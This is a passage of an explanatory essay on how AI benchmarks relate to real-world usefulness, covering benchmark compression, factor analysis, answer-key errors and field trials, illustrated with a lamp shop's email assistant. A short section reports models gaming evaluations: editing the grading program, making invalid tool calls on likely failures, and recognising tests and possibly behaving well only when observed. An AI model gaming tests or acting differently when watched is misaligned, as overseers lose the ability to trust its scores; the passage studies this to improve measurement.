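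She can only make this repair if she notices the gap. People who gave up without writing aren't in the inbox, so no sample from it will include them. OpenAI's tests had this kind of gap when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, because none of them specifically measured flattery.

### Questions that repeat one another

Public benchmarks often contain far more questions than anyone needs to compare models. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used a model's answers to 100 questions to estimate its score on all of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. The estimates were off by about 2 points on average.

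They chose the questions using the results of models that had already taken the full test. The simplest version of the method groups questions that the same models tend to get right and picks the most typical question from each group. If a group contains 280 of the 14,000 questions, the question picked from it counts for 2% of the estimated score. A model that answers this one question correctly gets credit for all 280.

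Their preferred version uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams such as the SAT. In its simplest form, the theory gives each model $l$ an ability $\theta_l$ and each question $i$ two numbers, so that the chance of a correct answer is

$$p_{il} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_i \theta_l - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ reflects how hard the question is, and $\alpha_i$ how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Maia Polo and colleagues used several abilities for each model instead of one. They estimated a new model's abilities from the 100 answers, then used the formula to predict its answers to the other 13,900 questions.

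Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used results from more than 5,000 models to build *metabench*, which cuts six benchmarks from 28,632 questions to 858 and still recovers a model's average score with a typical error of 0.58 points. For a model that scores 65%, 858 independent questions chosen at random would leave a standard error of about 1.6 points. The selected questions do better because models' mistakes follow regular patterns, so each answer helps predict many others. Even when Kipnis and colleagues drew up to 200 questions at random from each benchmark, they could predict the full score with a median error below 3 points.

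These studies are about sampling and don't help with coverage. If a system scores 80% on the owner's 20,000 emails when its true score is 68%, it will also score 80% on a perfect 100-email summary of them. Compression can even make coverage slightly worse. Before choosing their questions, Kipnis and colleagues removed those where a model's result barely correlated with its total score. Many of these were probably faulty or pointless, but a good question about an ability that the rest of the benchmark doesn't test would show the same low correlation.

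The short versions can also fail for unusual models. Maia Polo and colleagues tested theirs on 40 models specialised for fields such as biology, finance or code. The simple grouping method became noticeably less accurate, while the method based on item response theory became only slightly less accurate. The researchers expect larger errors for a model that fails easy questions but answers hard ones, because its mistakes would not follow the pattern of earlier models.

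The shop couldn't copy either method, because the owner doesn't have results from hundreds of assistants on her emails. But she can still infer from these methods that a few hundred varied emails may be nearly as good as 20,000 similar ones, and spend the time she saves looking for kinds of email the suite lacks.

### A few factors behind many scores

Whole benchmarks also repeat one another. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, in areas including mathematics, coding, tool use and long documents. Developers report only some scores for each model, so only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. The researchers hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them from the rest.

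They first stretched the scale near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%. On this scale, their prediction for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \mu + a_m + c_b + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ shows how good the model is in general, and $c_b$ shows how easy the benchmark is. The last two terms adjust for a model that suits some benchmarks better than others. Half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the hidden score. With a model's results on five well-chosen benchmarks, the median error for the others was 3.93 points.

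Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that two factors largely determine a model's benchmark scores. One is general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The other separates fields, with long documents and coding at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other.

The exact number of factors is less certain than the overlap between benchmarks. The evidence for two factors is partly that they explained more than 90% of the differences between models wherever the table had no gaps. But those complete parts were small, such as 42 models on four benchmarks or six models on 13. Four benchmarks can have at most four factors, so it isn't surprising that two factors cover nearly everything. Predictions also got worse when the researchers allowed a third factor, but that would happen even if a third factor existed and the table was too empty to estimate it.

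The owner mainly needs to know whether a benchmark measures the ability in its name. Psychologists have long had the same problem with personality tests, and they look for two patterns. Scores on two mathematics tests should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). If all the tests correlate equally well with one another, there is little reason to think that any of them measures mathematics in particular.

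Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for these patterns in the results of 4,395 openly available models. The tasks were 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, on things like counting objects, spotting sarcasm and following a series of swaps. Kearns used factor analysis, which explains many scores by a few hidden abilities. It assumes that a model's score on task $i$ is

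$$x_i = \ell_{i1} f_1 + \ell_{i2} f_2 + \dots + \ell_{ik} f_k + e_i$$

where each $f$ is the amount of one hidden ability the model has, each $\ell$ is how much the task depends on that ability, and $e_i$ is whatever is peculiar to the task, such as confusing wording. The method sees only the scores and has to work out both the abilities and their weights.

The ordinary version of this analysis found one dominant ability, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar factor and called it artificial general ability. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, since models with more parameters tend to do better at everything. His alternative lets size affect each ability directly. It also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, which starts at the score a model would get by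 guessing and levels off near 100%.

| Version of the analysis | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, size left out | 72% | 16% |
| S-shaped curve, size left out | 41% | 37% |
| S-shaped curve, size included | 41% | 36% |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by model size. The table suggests a different explanation, because the factor had already split in two when he changed the shape of the curve, before he added size to the analysis. Even a factor that tracks size can be a real ability, since bigger models may be better at most things.

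He also left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and tested whether the abilities he had identified from the others could predict its scores. He learned the relationship from the weakest 80% of models and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that also summarises scores in a few numbers, but the difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.64$). Predicting from model size alone gave an error of 3.56. A few abilities therefore seem to provide useful information that model size doesn't, though it is unclear which method extracts them best.

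The abilities are hard to name. In Kearns's preferred analysis, the largest covers tasks such as counting, reading tables and guessing which film someone would like. The next covers sarcasm, jokes and judgements about causes, and a third covers keeping track of a changing situation. These abilities don't closely match the labels on most benchmarks. If a supplier tells the owner its model scored 90% on a customer-service benchmark, she should ask whether models that do well on it also do well on other customer-service tests, and whether a mathematics benchmark would have predicted the result equally well.

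This kind of analysis can't find an ability that none of the tasks requires. Every question in Kearns's data was multiple choice, so his factors don't measure the ability to write a tactful reply to someone whose lamp arrived broken.

### Equal on the test, different in use

A gap in coverage can also hide differences between systems. Suppose the owner tries two assistants that each handle 80% of first emails, but one handles 40% of disputes and the other 70%. Their true success rates are 68% and 77%, but her suite shows a tie. Adding more examples of the same kind would make the tie more convincing without revealing the difference.

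Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described this problem in 2020 and called it underspecification. They trained groups of models on the same data by the same method, changing only random details such as the starting weights. The models in each group did almost equally well on the usual test. They differed much more when conditions changed, for example when photographs were distorted or when eye scans came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

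The usual test could not separate these models because several different policies fit the training data equally well. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, and the difference matters only when the system encounters something new. D'Amour's team worked mostly with much smaller and narrower systems than today's language models, so the differences may not be the same size in language models. But the reasoning applies to any system whose test data resemble its training data.

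These gaps are a particular problem for a shop that retrains its assistant every night. The assistant's score on first emails could stay at 80% all year while its success rate on disputes fell from 70% to 40%. To detect the drop, the owner would need to test each new version on a separate set of emails from unusual conditions.

### What test makers leave out

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers to see how researchers choose what goes into a test. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned something with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. That leaves only about 41% of the papers with a definition that most people in the field would accept.

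Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning someone's question into a working database query. Around 41% relied at least partly on invented tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a made-up conversation believe. At least 27% used some material because it was easy to get, much as the owner did when she exported first emails. This can introduce gaps that are hard to see. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it would cope with awkward ones.

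Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the test measured what its makers said it did, even though Bean and colleagues counted arguments as well as data. A paper could qualify just by explaining why its design should reflect what users want.

The review covers only papers from leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out more recent work and tests that companies publish themselves. A second expert independently checked only 46 of the papers, and agreed with the first only moderately often. The exact percentages could shift by a few points, but only a large error would change the finding that few tests use complete real tasks.

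Much of this is due to cost. About 81% of the papers scored at least part of the test by exact match with a stored answer. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the usual design of a reasoning test, in which the tasks consist only of text, the answers are easy to mark, and a human expert can finish within a few hours and beat the machine. Epoch AI considers this design obsolete because the best models now score close to the maximum on most tests that follow it.

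The recipe leaves out images, long projects and work that only a person can judge. Many test makers follow it, so their benchmarks tend to have the same gaps, and combining a dozen of them doesn't help. At a staff gathering, Epoch AI's researchers laid out the parts of an IKEA kit, gave models the instruction booklet and asked in which step each part first appeared. The best models got about 40% right on a task that people seemed able to do in well under half an hour. The test used a single kit and had no proper human comparison, so the 40% is only a rough indication. But Epoch AI says one person can still make an interesting benchmark with images in a week, which suggests such gaps are not hard to find.

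For work that is hard to mark, Epoch AI suggests using the judges that a profession already has. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as the students'. A system could also submit papers to a conference or stories to a competition. If an experienced employee at the lamp shop already reviews new colleagues' replies, she could review the assistant's too, without knowing who wrote each one.

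Epoch AI still sees a use for the older kind of test. When a system fails at a long job, a narrow test can help diagnose whether it reasoned badly or failed for some other reason, even if the test's score is a poor forecast.

### Errors in the answer key

Some test questions have the wrong answer labeled as correct. Kearns lists these labeling mistakes among the reasons that scores can mislead. They matter more as systems improve.

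Suppose that for 1,000 of the owner's 20,000 emails, her note on how to handle the case is wrong, perhaps because she wrote it before changing her refund policy. An assistant that follows the current policy will be marked wrong on all 1,000. If it scores 80%, it fails 4,000 emails, and a quarter of those failures are due to her errors. If a later version scores 94%, it fails only 1,200, and five in six are due to her errors, so most of the failures someone would study to improve the assistant would not be its mistakes.

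A very high score on a test with known errors is a reason for suspicion. A flawless assistant would score 95% on this suite, so one that scored 98% would have to be giving some of the outdated answers, most likely because it had seen the suite in training.

To find the errors, someone has to work through the questions again. Starting with the ones that the best systems fail is efficient, since wrong answers in the key collect there. But this finds only the questions where good replies are marked wrong. The key may also accept bad replies, for instance if it checks that a refund was offered but not whether the customer was entitled to it. These replies are scored as passes, so the owner also has to audit a random sample of emails that the assistant passed.

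When a model has seen the questions in advance, the error goes in the other direction. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, the school mathematics problems described earlier. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them, probably because the original problems were in their training data. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some questions secret.

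A system can also lose points for its formatting. About 21% of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a particular format, which can itself be difficult for a model to produce.

### When the system affects its own score

A capable model can also cheat on the tests, and its score then depends on how the testers count the cheating.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, summarises a model's results by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 100 attempts at tasks that take people about four hours, a model might solve 45 honestly, fail 35, and pass the other 20 by cheating, for example by editing the program that marks its work.

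| How testers count the 20 cheating attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failures | 45% |
| Left out | 56% |
| As successes | 65% |

The model's horizon is below four hours if cheating counts as failure and above four hours under either of the other rules. The same 100 attempts therefore produce three different horizons, and more attempts would not eliminate the differences.

The best rule depends on the question. Someone who wants usable work should count cheating as failure, because the work isn't done. Someone worried about what a model could do if it tried may find the resulting score too low, since the model might have been able to solve some of those 20 tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out is risky because it assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. Cursor, for example, was discarding attempts with invalid tool calls, so its model learned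 to make such calls on just those tasks where it was likely to fail. Testers should ideally publish the count of each kind of attempt, so that readers can apply their own rule.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. Cursor's research lead says that a coding model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and then tries tricks that it doesn't use in the real product. In that case, the test makes the model look worse than it is. A model could also behave well only when observed, which is more worrying for safety tests because it would pass them.

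The assistant could easily recognize the owner's test emails. They might have no earlier messages attached, or contain order numbers that the shop stopped using last year. Suppose the assistant follows the refund policy in 99% of emails that look like tests and 90% of the rest. The owner will measure 99% however many emails she adds, as long as they all look like tests. She can check for this by mixing test emails with real ones and having a person or another model sort them. If the sorter does much better than chance, the assistant may be able to tell them apart too. That wouldn't prove that it behaves differently, but she would know which clues to remove before running the suite again.

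### What a correct ranking is worth

Despite these faults, benchmarks are quite good at ranking systems. In Hardt's account of ImageNet, for example, the better model usually stayed better on other collections of photographs. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, predicted scores ranked pairs of models correctly 92% of the time, with a five-point margin allowed on the true scores. A model's rank on their general factor also agreed closely with its rank by average score (rank correlation 0.89).

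This supports the use of composite indices, which combine many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a well-known example. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite an analysis of it that found a general-capability factor and a smaller pattern that depends on which company made the model. An index averages out many of the faults of single tests, such as an odd scoring rule or leaked questions. If the owner knows only that one of two suppliers' models is well ahead on such an index, she should probably try that one first.

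An index is less useful when models have similar scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running the same test twice can change a score by one to three points, and using different testing software can change it by more than five. If the leading models are two points apart, their order may depend on who ran the test. Averaging also can't remove a fault that all the benchmarks share, such as leaving out work that is hard to mark.

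Even a perfect ranking of AI systems doesn't show how well any of them will perform in use. Suppose three assistants score 90%, 85% and 80% on a public benchmark. Their success rates in the shop could be 88%, 80% and 70%, or 45%, 44% and 43%. The ranking is correct in both cases, but in the second, even the best assistant fails more than half the time, so the owner should keep answering her emails herself.

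Suppose each email the assistant handles well saves the shop £2 of staff time, and each one it handles badly costs £6 in refunds and efforts to restore goodwill. The assistant saves more than it costs only if its success rate is above 75%. On 1,000 emails, a success rate of 80% would earn the shop £400, and the true rate of 68% would lose it £560. The assistant might be the best on the market at either rate. To find out whether the success rate is above 75%, the owner has to test the assistant on emails her customers send and find out what happened to those customers afterwards.

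## Trials that compare test scores with results in use

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 conversation with Patel, Ilya Sutskever asked why AI models do so well on hard tests when their effect on the economy lags so far behind. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the example of a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

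Sutskever suggested that developers who train a model by RL take inspiration from the tests when choosing its practice tasks, probably without meaning to, because they want good scores when they release it. Patel described this as reward hacking by the researchers rather than the model. If the resulting skill carries over poorly to other work, scores will rise faster than usefulness. Sutskever compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but then has a less successful career than a student who did well after 100 hours.

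This is a hypothesis, and a gap between test scores and results in use could have other causes. A test may cover only part of what users need, or people may fail to get a model to produce answers it can give. Several groups have run trials that measure the gap, and some also show where it arises.

### Timing developers with and without AI

METR, which also measures models' time horizons, ran one of the best-known trials. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they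 mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI was

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI not allowed}]} - 1$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
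| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measurement | +19% |

A task that took two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but the developers had expected about an hour and a half. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, so the slowdown may have been slight, but the forecasts were clearly wrong. Even after the trial, the developers believed AI had saved them time. If the lamp shop's staff say the assistant saves them an hour a day, the owner should time their work to check.

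Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. The developers knew their projects very well. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. We can't assume that AI would also slow down a beginner writing a small program.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The intervals run from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown for the returning developers and from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown for the new ones, so AI may not have saved either group any time.

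METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If she holds back four of the five tasks where AI helps, the trial will measure a saving of only about 8%.

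METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. It couldn't measure time reliably when a developer ran several AI agents at once. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data is very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones where AI might have helped more.

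### Code that passes the tests

METR also examined whether automatic tests had made the tools seem more useful than they were. Its *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from projects in the first trial. The agent's code passed the project developers' own tests 38% of the time. Researchers then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that a project could have used without changes.

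Four of the 15 had passed the tests. None of the four came with adequate tests for the new code, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. The researchers estimated that fixing each of the four would take an average of 26 minutes, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had needed for the whole task, so the agent's work still had some value. But the researchers did not work on these projects, and they describe their time estimates as very rough.

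METR (2026) later made the comparison on a larger scale with maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had screened for unfair tests.

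Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. On this scale, models scored 24 points lower on average with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

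METR treats the 68% as exact in its calculation, although the figure comes from only 47 changes. Even if the true figure were 54%, the gap would still be about 15 points.

The automatic tests check only whether the code behaves correctly in the cases somebody thought to test. Maintainers also rejected changes that they found badly written, that broke other parts of the project, or that passed the tests without solving the problem. But maintainers can't tell from reading a change whether it will benefit the people who use the software.

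METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. This makes it hard to draw conclusions about Sutskever's hypothesis. A model that had practised mostly on passing tests would probably neglect style and documentation, but so would a capable newcomer who didn't know the project's rules. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving an agent the rules and a reviewer's comments. If it then wrote acceptable code, a lack of instructions would be the main explanation. If it learned to meet one project's standards but made the same mistakes in the next, poor generalisation would be the better explanation.

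### Medical advice with a user in between

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten invented medical cases, chose what to do on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Doctors had decided the correct answers beforehand.

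When the researchers gave the models the full text of each case, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group, which didn't use the models, chose the right action about as often as the people who did, but was better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of at most about 48%, still far below the models' 94.9%.

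Transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole case. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later.

Users then failed to pick out many of the correct suggestions. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and about 34% of these were right. Of the conditions that users went on to name, 39% were right, only slightly better than the models' full lists. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was correctly told to get emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

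Scores on exam questions did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but how well they did on a case was unrelated to how well real people did on it. A company that tests its assistant only on simulated customers could similarly misjudge how well it works for real ones.

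Sutskever's explanation isn't needed for this gap, because the models did much better on the same cases when they had all the information. Most of the drop in performance arose in the exchange between the model and the user. The shop's test emails avoid part of this problem because real customers wrote them. But if the owner had kept only emails with an order number and a clear photo of the damage, her test would resemble the one in which the models worked alone.

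The participants weren't ill, and someone with real symptoms might panic or might describe them more carefully. The models were also old by the time the results appeared. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, a skill the licensing exams don't test.

### Novices in a laboratory

Biosecurity researchers worry that AI could help untrained people produce dangerous viruses, partly because models outperform experts on some written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models also help beginners in a real laboratory. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and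 OpenAI.

Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial gives little evidence for or against an effect of the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculate that, at the rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

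The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. It suggests that novices are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind when they use a model, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices succeed without a model, that interval means between 15% and 52% would succeed with one. The data are therefore compatible with some harm, no effect or a large benefit, though the estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%.

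More detailed measures also favoured people with models, who were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, though that difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.059$). An owner who counted only the complaints that the assistant settled completely could miss similar progress, such as the assistant starting to collect the right details before handing a case to her.

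The effect looks much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers novices who answered questions and wrote code instead of handling cells. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. One of the tests, which required long answers about virology, showed no clear benefit.

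Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons why benchmark results differed from those in the laboratory. Experts write the benchmark questions and use the right technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image to them.

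The low success rate is reassuring, because it is safer if novices can't do this well. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Models have improved since, and people may get better at using them.

### Experts who judge finished work

Some researchers build benchmarks from paid work and have people judge the results, which is quicker than running a trial. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used tasks that professionals in 44 occupations wrote based on their own jobs. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

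Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model could save. Suppose an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the job by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the time for the review, $H$ is the time to do the job by hand, and $w$ is the model's win rate. On average, $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as a person, and its win rate was 39%. The expected time therefore falls from 404 minutes to about 360, a speed-up of only 1.12 times. With a win rate below about 27%, the expert would lose time by trying the model at all. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, was well below that.

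The calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they rated about 3% of it as catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer and recommending fraud. The calculation also assumes that the expert notices when the work is bad.

Expert graders can assess accuracy, layout and tone, which automatic tests mostly can't. But they agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and they judged finished documents without finding out what happened when somebody used them. The instructions also contained everything the model needed to know, whereas at the shop, working out what a customer wants is often most of the job. When the researchers shortened the instructions to 42% of their length and left GPT-5 to work out the rest, its results got worse.

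*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offers another measure, based on paid freelance work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed it. Agents could automate only about 2.5% of the work, according to Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the summary of a conference talk.

Both figures can be right, because they measure different things on different tasks. GDPval's 47.6% is the share of comparisons in which a judge found the model's document at least as good as a professional's. GDPval leaves out jobs that depend on specialised company software, private information or discussions with other people. The Index measures how much freelance work an agent can take over. Neither figure is the share of jobs that AI can do. Newer models may do considerably better on both.

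Scale AI links the low figure to the difficulty of checking the work, saying that models have improved quickly where a program can easily verify an answer and slowly where feedback is weak or late. That fits Sutskever's hypothesis, since developers can most readily build training tasks whose answers are easy to check. But freelance projects may just be harder than the usual tests. A fairer comparison would use projects of similar length and difficulty, half of them easy to check and half not.

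### Which output to count

Researchers who measure real work still have to decide what counts as output. Becker and colleagues discuss earlier field studies in which AI raised developers' output by 14% to 51%. Those studies used measures such as lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests (changes that a developer asks a project to accept). These counts can rise without more work getting done, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose or a developer may split one change into three. In Becker and colleagues' own trial, developers defined each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it, so splitting the work afterwards could not improve the result.

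A large increase in output at one stage can also lead to a smaller increase, or none, at the next. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work on a software release, and the rest is planning, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the team can publish only about 30% more releases. Even then, the number of people who download the software may stay the same.

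The lamp shop has a similar chain of measures:

| Measure in software | Counterpart at the shop | How it could rise without progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code or commits | Words or emails sent | The assistant sends three emails where one would do |
| Changes that maintainers accept | Replies that an experienced colleague would send unchanged | The colleague gets used to mediocre replies |
| Releases | Complaints closed | Customers give up |
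| Downloads | Customers who keep their lamp and order again | The shop runs a sale |

The owner would call it progress if more complaints ended with the customer satisfied and the lamp working, at no greater cost in refunds. She would also count a fall in the staff time each complaint takes, from the first email until the problem is settled. If a quick reply from the assistant leads to two more emails and a phone call, that total includes them. Becker and colleagues used a similar measure, which included the time developers spent revising their work after a review. The owner would not count more emails as progress, and might well see them as a drawback. An increase in replies that a good colleague would send is better evidence, but only about the replies.

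### Where tests and trials agree

Benchmarks can still predict some results in real use. In METR's *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on benchmark tasks that took a person an hour. On the real projects, it passed the tests 38% of the time, on tasks that took people 1.3 hours on average. The benchmark predicted fairly well how often the agent would pass tests on real work, but not whether anyone could use the code.

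Newer models also did better both on the tests and with maintainers. Maintainers' approval seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, by about 9.6 points a year, but METR treats this as weak evidence. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In biology, the tests and the laboratory trial both suggest that models help novices, but the estimated size of the benefit differs.

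The medical trial is the main exception. Its exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with a model, likely because the exam questions included all the relevant facts, while the participants had to decide which facts to mention. The owner can probably rely more on benchmarks when choosing a system to look up orders, where the assistant gets the facts from a database, than when choosing one to deal with upset customers.

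### What the trials leave uncertain

Trials are slow. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the results in February 2026, by which time companies had released several generations of newer models. METR tested no model later than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its merge study, and says newer ones might perform differently. A company that waited for trial results before choosing a model would usually be choosing between models that had already been replaced.

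A trial also measures the system and its users together. Only 44% of the developers in METR's first trial had used Cursor before, and Hong's novices had four hours of training in how to use models. Such results are too pessimistic for someone who wants to know the most a model could achieve. But the shop owner needs to know how well the assistant works for customers who have had no training and may describe their problems imperfectly.

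Cheaper evidence has its own faults. METR (2026) regards surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, because they cost little but people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. The developers who wrongly thought AI had saved them 20% of their time are an example. METR adds that records of everyday AI use at work are plentiful and cover many kinds of task, but the people and tasks in them are not a random sample. At the shop, staff might give the assistant only the easy emails, which would make its success rate higher than it would be across all emails.

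The owner could run a small trial herself by flipping a coin to decide whether the assistant or a member of staff handles each new complaint. She would have to do this for every complaint, including the ones her staff would rather keep, and follow each to its end. But the nightly training would keep changing the assistant during the trial. Over eight weeks, the length of Hong's trial, customers would deal with 56 versions. From the average result, she could learn whether the assistant had been worth using over that period, but not whether the last version was better than the first.

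## Measuring whether a system improves with experience

The owner of the lamp shop may find that her assistant was worth using over eight weeks and still not know whether it was getting better. Even with a trustworthy score out of 100 for each week, she would have to decide how to combine the weekly scores.

Suppose someone is choosing between two assistants, A and B. A scores 70 every week. B learns as it goes, so its score climbs steadily from 40 to 80 over ten weeks and then stays there.

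| Week | A's score | B's score | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| 8 | 70 | 71 | 560 | 444 |
| 10 | 70 | 80 | 700 | 600 |
| 20 | 70 | 80 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 30 | 70 | 80 | 2,100 | 2,200 |

B does better than A from week 8 on, but it starts so badly that its total doesn't catch up with A's until week 20. The owner should choose A if she plans to sell the shop in week 15, and B if she plans to keep it for years.

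The choice also depends on how much early mistakes matter. If B's ten weeks of learning fall in the Christmas rush, when the shop gets three times as many emails, B ends them 300 points behind instead of 100 and doesn't catch up until week 40. If the owner discounts later weeks with a $\gamma$ of 0.9 per week, B never catches up, because the later weeks, when it does better, count too little. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, B comes out well ahead.

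### Agents that never stop learning

Behdin and colleagues took their definition of a continual problem, one in which none of the best agents ever stops learning, from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023). Abel and colleagues start with a set of fixed strategies, called a basis. For an assistant built on a neural network, the basis could contain every strategy that some setting of the network's weights would produce. An agent learns by switching between these strategies in response to experience, and it stops learning if it eventually behaves like one of them forever.

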